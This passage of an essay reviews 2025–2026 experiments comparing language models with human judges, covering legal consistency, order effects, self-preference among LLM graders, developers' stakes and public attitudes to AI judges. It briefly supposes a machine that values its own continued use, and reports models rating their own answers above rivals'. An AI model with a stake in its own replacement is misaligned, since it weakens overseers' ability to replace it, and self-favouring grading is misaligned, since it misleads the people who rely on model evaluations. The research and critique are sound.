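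The defenders of machines also face a difficulty, because some of them recommend machines for having nothing at stake, while Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a machine without feelings could have its own aims and be better or worse off depending on whether they succeeded. Both views may be true of different machines. A machine that could value B's recovery for its own sake could also value other things, such as its own continued use, and would then have a stake in some of the cases it judged. A hospital should not, for example, ask such a machine to decide whether to replace it with a competitor's product.

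## Tests of AI judges, 2025 and 2026

Researchers have begun giving language models the same case files that human judges worked from in earlier experiments. The best models apply the law more consistently than the judges did. It is harder to tell whether the models are fair or merely unresponsive, and whether they are as disinterested as they look.

### A war crimes appeal

Momčilo Perišić, the highest-ranking officer in the Yugoslav army during the civil war of the 1990s, gave substantial support to the Bosnian Serb forces that attacked Muslim civilians. An international tribunal convicted him in 2011 of aiding and abetting their crimes. Its appeal judges overturned the conviction in 2013 because prosecutors had not proved that he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes.

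The tribunal's other decisions conflicted on whether prosecutors had to prove this, which made the case useful for an experiment. In 2016 the lawyers Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide a version of the appeal within an hour. Half the judges read a precedent that supported upholding the conviction, and the other half read one that supported overturning it. Spamann and Klöhn also invented two defendants. Ante Horvat, a Croat, deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Neither man's later behaviour had any obvious bearing on whether he had aided the crimes.

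In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o each of the four versions of the appeal 25 times. GPT-4o was OpenAI's latest model when they began. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, including 91 law students whom Spamann and Klöhn tested later. The percentages follow from the between-group differences that Posner and Saran report.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
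|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (remorseful) | Upholding | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Horvat (remorseful) | Overturning | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Vuković (unrepentant) | Upholding | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Vuković (unrepentant) | Overturning | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Overall, GPT-4o upheld the conviction 98 per cent of the time when the precedent supported doing so and 76 per cent when it did not. The defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges upheld the conviction 93 per cent of the time for Vuković and 56 per cent for Horvat, and the precedent had no significant effect on them.

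The judges' sympathy for Horvat is less certain than those averages suggest, because nearly all the evidence for it comes from the first row of the table. When the precedent supported overturning the conviction, they treated the two men almost alike. They were also twice as likely to uphold Horvat's conviction when the precedent supported overturning it as when it supported upholding it, which neither law nor sympathy explains. Only eight of the 31 judges overturned the conviction, and three of those wrote reasons suggesting that they had meant to uphold it. The two defendants differed in nationality as well as remorse, so some judges may have been responding to nationality.

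GPT-4o did not always follow precedent either. It upheld the conviction about three times in four even when the precedent supported overturning it, and Posner and Saran suspect that it tends to uphold lower-court decisions. It also worked from its own summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment because the judgment, at about 164,000 words, was too long for it to process at once. The human judges could open the full text, though none can have read much of it in an hour.

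To make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, Posner and Saran told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. It then mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt, and the precedent no longer made a significant difference. When they asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction in every version.

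The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Eric Posner thinks AI has learned the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out judges' other motives, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on his April 2026 lecture. He also doubts that the reasons AI systems give produced their decisions. That objection is fair, but it seems to apply to some of the human judges too.

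Posner counts the model's resemblance to law students against it, and asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. An earlier version of the paper argued that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like the students, unless students are better judges than professionals. It also argued that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. This is a real advantage, but the experiment is a weak example of it, since it is not obvious that overturning a man's conviction because he was sorry afterwards avoids a bad result.

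### A car crash in Kansas or Nebraska

War crimes appeals are rare, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges, which used a more ordinary case. In that case, Beatrice Parker was badly injured in a crash while her friend Gary Rodgers was driving. A court valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the size of her award depended on which state's law applied.

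The case was in Wyoming in half the versions and in South Dakota in the other half. Wyoming applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both friends had lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which friend was more sympathetic, using details such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer.

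GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52 per cent of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges showed a significant preference for the more sympathetic party, which is another reason not to give too much weight to the judges' sympathy for Horvat.

The judges' answers did show a pattern, though. Only 31 per cent applied the cap, when the law as Klerman and Spamann read it required 46 per cent to do so. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges read the gruesome description of Parker's injuries and thought it unjust to deny her full compensation. Many judges have shown the same dislike of caps in real cases. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck them down, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, after the experiment.

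If this explanation is right, the judges were responding to how badly Parker had been hurt, whether or not they liked her. Defenders of concern would recognise that response, and many people would admire it, but it made the judges worse at their task of deciding which state's law applied.

Posner and Saran doubt that every departure by the judges from the expected answer was a mistake. South Dakota's test lists several factors, including where the injury happened, and one judge who chose Kansas law pointed out that Parker had received all her treatment there. But judges also departed from Wyoming's much clearer rule. When that rule required the cap, only a third of the judges applied it if Parker was the more sympathetic party, compared with all of them if Rodgers was. With about eight judges for each version, this difference may be due to chance.

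GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, GPT-4o did so 90 per cent of the time, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 did so only 50 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 was consistent and favoured neither Parker nor Rodgers, but half its verdicts were wrong because it always chose the law of the friends' home state, which was right in South Dakota and wrong in Wyoming.

### Telling fairness from blindness

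In both of Posner and Saran's experiments, the sympathetic facts were supposed to be irrelevant in every version. A fair judge would ignore Horvat's remorse when deciding whether he aided a crime, because she knows it has no bearing on that question. A judge who could not recognise remorse, or did not understand why it would ever matter, would also ignore it and get the same perfect score.

A better test would make the same fact relevant in one version and irrelevant in another. Researchers could mention Horvat's remorse in the middle of a long file, without drawing attention to it, and leave it out of a second file. They would ask some judges whether to uphold his conviction, where remorse is irrelevant, and others how long his sentence should be, where courts often treat remorse as a reason for a shorter sentence.

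| Judge | Does remorse change the verdict on guilt? | Does remorse change the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | No | Yes |
| Blind to remorse | No | No |
| Led by sympathy | Yes | Yes |

Researchers would have to choose the fact carefully. Posner and Saran point out that a judge might treat remorse as evidence that the defendant never had a guilty mind, which would make it relevant to the conviction. A model might also have learned that lawyers mention remorse at sentencing, and could pass the test without understanding remorse. An unfamiliar fact would make this harder. For example, the defendant might have an illness that makes cold rooms painful, which has nothing to do with his guilt but matters a good deal in choosing his prison.

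Existing studies of sentencing do not settle the question. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study treats the average as a conservative benchmark and concludes that models may sentence more accurately than human judges. But a judge can come close to the average without considering the facts of the case. If three judges gave sentences of four, six and eight years, a program that answered "six years" without reading the file would match one judge and be closer to the average than the other two.

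### Picking out what matters

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models notice morally important facts. They asked six models and members of the public the same questions about 12 short moral scenarios from earlier research. The questions covered which features of each case mattered, how much and why, what to conclude, and what else it would help to know. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs.

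No model did significantly worse than the public on any question, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five. Its advantage was modest. Based on its score for picking out the important features, people would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time. The human answers were fairly strong, because the researchers had chosen the best of four to six for each scenario.

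Short scenarios contain little except the facts that matter, so their writers have already picked out most of what a model would need to notice. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that evaluated models' moral competence. They judged that only one gave models raw information and left them to find the morally relevant details, and that only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

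For their second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote new scenarios that hid the important facts among irrelevant ones, and they added professional philosophers to the comparison. This time several models did significantly worse than the human participants at identifying what mattered. A model that does well on the short scenarios might therefore miss B's wince if it were recorded among irrelevant details in long nursing notes.

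Here the models could overlook a harm, whereas participants in the experiments on stakes and empathy had little chance to. We would expect this result if concern helps a judge notice things, but it does not show that a lack of concern caused the models' failures. The models may simply have handled clutter badly. Developers have also released much stronger models since, and GPT-5's improvement on GPT-4o in the car crash case suggests that such results can quickly become outdated. Researchers could test the role of concern by giving the same scenarios to people with unusually high or low concern for others. If both groups noticed the harms equally well, concern would probably not explain the models' failures either.

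### Order, wording and the choice of model

Roderick Firth required his ideal observer to always react to the same act in the same way. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested a similar kind of consistency by giving GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified criminal cases. They changed the order of the incriminating and exonerating evidence, and sometimes asked for an interim opinion on guilt before the final one. The order clearly affected GPT-4o's verdicts and had less effect on GPT-5.2's. Human judges are also susceptible to such effects. Instructions designed to remove the bias did not reliably work.

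An order effect involves no preference for either side, but it could still regularly harm one side because trials follow a fixed order. If a model gave more weight to whatever it read last, the side that always spoke last would benefit across many cases.

*Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that changing the format of a question about a legal text could lead models to very different conclusions. The models' readings also correlated only weakly or moderately with people's.

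The choice of model can matter even more. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable offer when they could fully compensate the other party. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time.

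The two models disagreed, although neither stood to gain from the contract. Firth and Richard Brandt disagreed about whether fully informed observers with no stake would react alike. The models are far from ideal observers, but the difference between their answers is a reason not to assume that disinterested judges will agree. Both models were advising one party, and they might have answered differently if they had been ruling between two parties.

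If models differ this much as judges, whoever chooses the model will often determine the verdict. Don Blankenship spent about $3 million to influence which judge would sit on his company's appeal. A company that could name the model in its standard contracts might get the same advantage at almost no cost.

### Whether models favour their own work

Developers often use models to grade other models' answers, which lets researchers check for favouritism. *Manipulating Self-Preference in LLMs* reports that GPT-4 consistently rated its own answers above those of rival models. It also describes models that favoured their own summaries when human readers saw no difference in quality. Models that were better at recognising their own writing preferred it more strongly. The post sensibly counts a preference as a bias only when the model's own answer is not better.

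A model may favour its own answers for reasons other than loyalty. According to a comment on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a model asked to mark an answer may in effect answer the question itself and then compare the two. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of two-option questions right and always gives the same answer to the same question. When it marks its own work this way, it gives itself 100 per cent. A rival that is also right 80 per cent of the time, but makes its mistakes independently, agrees with it on only 68 per cent of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The model therefore marks an equally accurate rival 32 points lower, even if it cannot tell whose answers it is marking.

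The Decoder reports research in which AI judges tended to favour models that made errors similar to their own, which fits this explanation. Human examiners presumably also favour students who share their misconceptions.

Researchers can separate loyalty from similarity by changing only the named author. *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs* describes a method in which a model reviews identical code attributed to different AI systems and decides whether to accept it or send it for testing. If the model's decision changes with the attribution, it has something like what Firth called a particular interest. Otherwise, it is disinterested in Firth's sense, but it may still be a poor judge between itself and a rival.

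Similarity could matter in court even if no model ever showed loyalty. If a court and one side's lawyers used the same model, the court's model might rate that side's arguments higher just because they resembled its own writing. The other side would be right to complain, even though the bias was unintended.

*EigenBench* (2025) has models judge how well other models live up to a written set of values, then combines those judgments, giving more weight to the models that live up to the values best. The method assumes that a model whose behaviour fits the values better is also a better judge of whether others' behaviour does. This assumption may be true, and is a version of the old idea that good people see more clearly.

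A model could judge conduct well without behaving well itself. Snoswell and colleagues say that models understand morality far better than they act on it, and that their understanding does not predict their behaviour. The studies of psychopaths raised the possibility of a similar gap in people.

### The developer's stake

Even if a model has no preferences of its own, the company that made it does. The clearest problem would arise if that company were a party to the case. An American judge who owns a single share in a party has to withdraw. A model has a much closer connection to the company that trained it and can alter it, so OpenAI's models should not decide cases about OpenAI.

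Other cases would affect every developer at once. If a court had to decide whether training a model on copyrighted books was legal, every company that makes such models would have an interest in the answer, whichever one was being sued. The rule of necessity would not apply, because human judges would be available.

Commercial pressure could also come from customers. The University of Chicago Law School mentions AI-driven arbitration platforms, including one from the American Arbitration Association, whose providers promise faster and much cheaper decisions. A provider that relied on repeat business from large companies would gain if its system tended to decide in their favor. The mayor in *Ward v Monroeville* was in a similar position, because his town kept the fines he imposed. This incentive is a reason for outsiders to test such systems, but it does not show that any provider has biased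 one.

Developers influence verdicts even when they have nothing to gain from a particular case. Posner and Saran speculate that models follow the law so strictly in part because their designers built in guardrails that favour the rule of law. That may be a good choice, but a company made it without any say from the people who appear before an AI judge. Voters have at least some influence over the governments that choose human judges.

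Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments could have detected the effect of a developer's stake in the outcome, since no technology company was a party. Researchers could easily test for this by writing a dispute between a software company and a customer, giving the company the name of the model's developer in half the runs and a competitor's name in the rest, and comparing the verdicts.

### How people see AI judges

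People seem to give machines credit for having nothing to gain. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, participants read about companies that had appointed either an AI system or a human executive to make sure the companies followed ethical rules. In a version about a bank, participants rated the executive's ulterior motives at 4.36 on a seven-point scale and the AI's at 3.02. They also rated the bank itself more favorably with the AI in the job (5.24) than with the executive (4.21).

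The comparison put the human executive at a disadvantage, because participants also read that the bank paid its executives according to its profits. This gave the executive a stake in the outcome that the AI did not have. The result may show that people distrust a judge with a conflict of interest, as courts have assumed for centuries, but it does not show that they would prefer an AI to a person on a fixed salary.

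In another version, the researchers told some of the 601 participants that the AI or the executive had already put money before ethics in the past. The researchers expected this information to remove the AI's advantage. It made participants much less willing to buy from the company, but they still preferred the AI by about 0.3 points, the same as participants who weren't told. The researchers conclude that people have a deep-seated belief that humans are self-interested. But people may have preferred the AI partly for some reason unrelated to motives.

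The last experiment asked 302 people whether an AI or a human would act more ethically, on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant certainly the AI. The average answer was 47 when the job was to apply existing rules and 34 when it was to decide what the rules should be, so people leaned towards the human in both cases. About a third of those who considered the first job mentioned that AI lacks ulterior motives, compared with 18 per cent of those who considered the second. That reasoning does not account for the company, which chose the AI and would profit if it were lenient.

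Other research finds that people resist moral judgments they think a machine has made. In *A moral Turing test* (*PLOS One*, 2026), Garcia, Qian and Palminteri showed people justifications for various choices and asked them to guess whether a human or a language model had written each one. Participants guessed correctly less than 75 per cent of the time. They were less likely to agree with a judgment if they believed it came from AI, whoever had actually written it. Yet they had no overall preference for the human justifications, and in particularly difficult moral scenarios they favoured the machine's. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), with 230 participants, found a similar bias against judgments believed to come from AI.

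Participants formed their own beliefs about who had written each answer, so disliking an answer may have led them to think a machine wrote it, rather than the reverse. Garcia and colleagues found that people tended to disagree with answers that counted up lives, and suggest that people may expect AI to favour such calculations. Researchers can avoid this problem by labelling the answers themselves. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, which discusses experiments on identical judgments from a human or an AI, suggests that reactions may depend on the kind of decision, especially when moral norms are ambiguous.

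*Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) finds that people judge an AI's moral verdict partly by whether it matches what they already believe and partly by their general attitude to AI. It concludes that this makes AI less promising as a mediator. Hobbes thought the losing side could accept an arbitrator who gained nothing from the other side's victory, but a loser who judges the arbitrator by the verdict will be harder to satisfy.

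Posner expects judges to rely on AI more and more behind the scenes, but he doesn't want it to decide cases that could go either way. In his lecture, he said he wants a human to flip the coin in those cases "so we can argue about it". His objection can't be that AI would be biased, because a coin, like AI, has no stake in the outcome.
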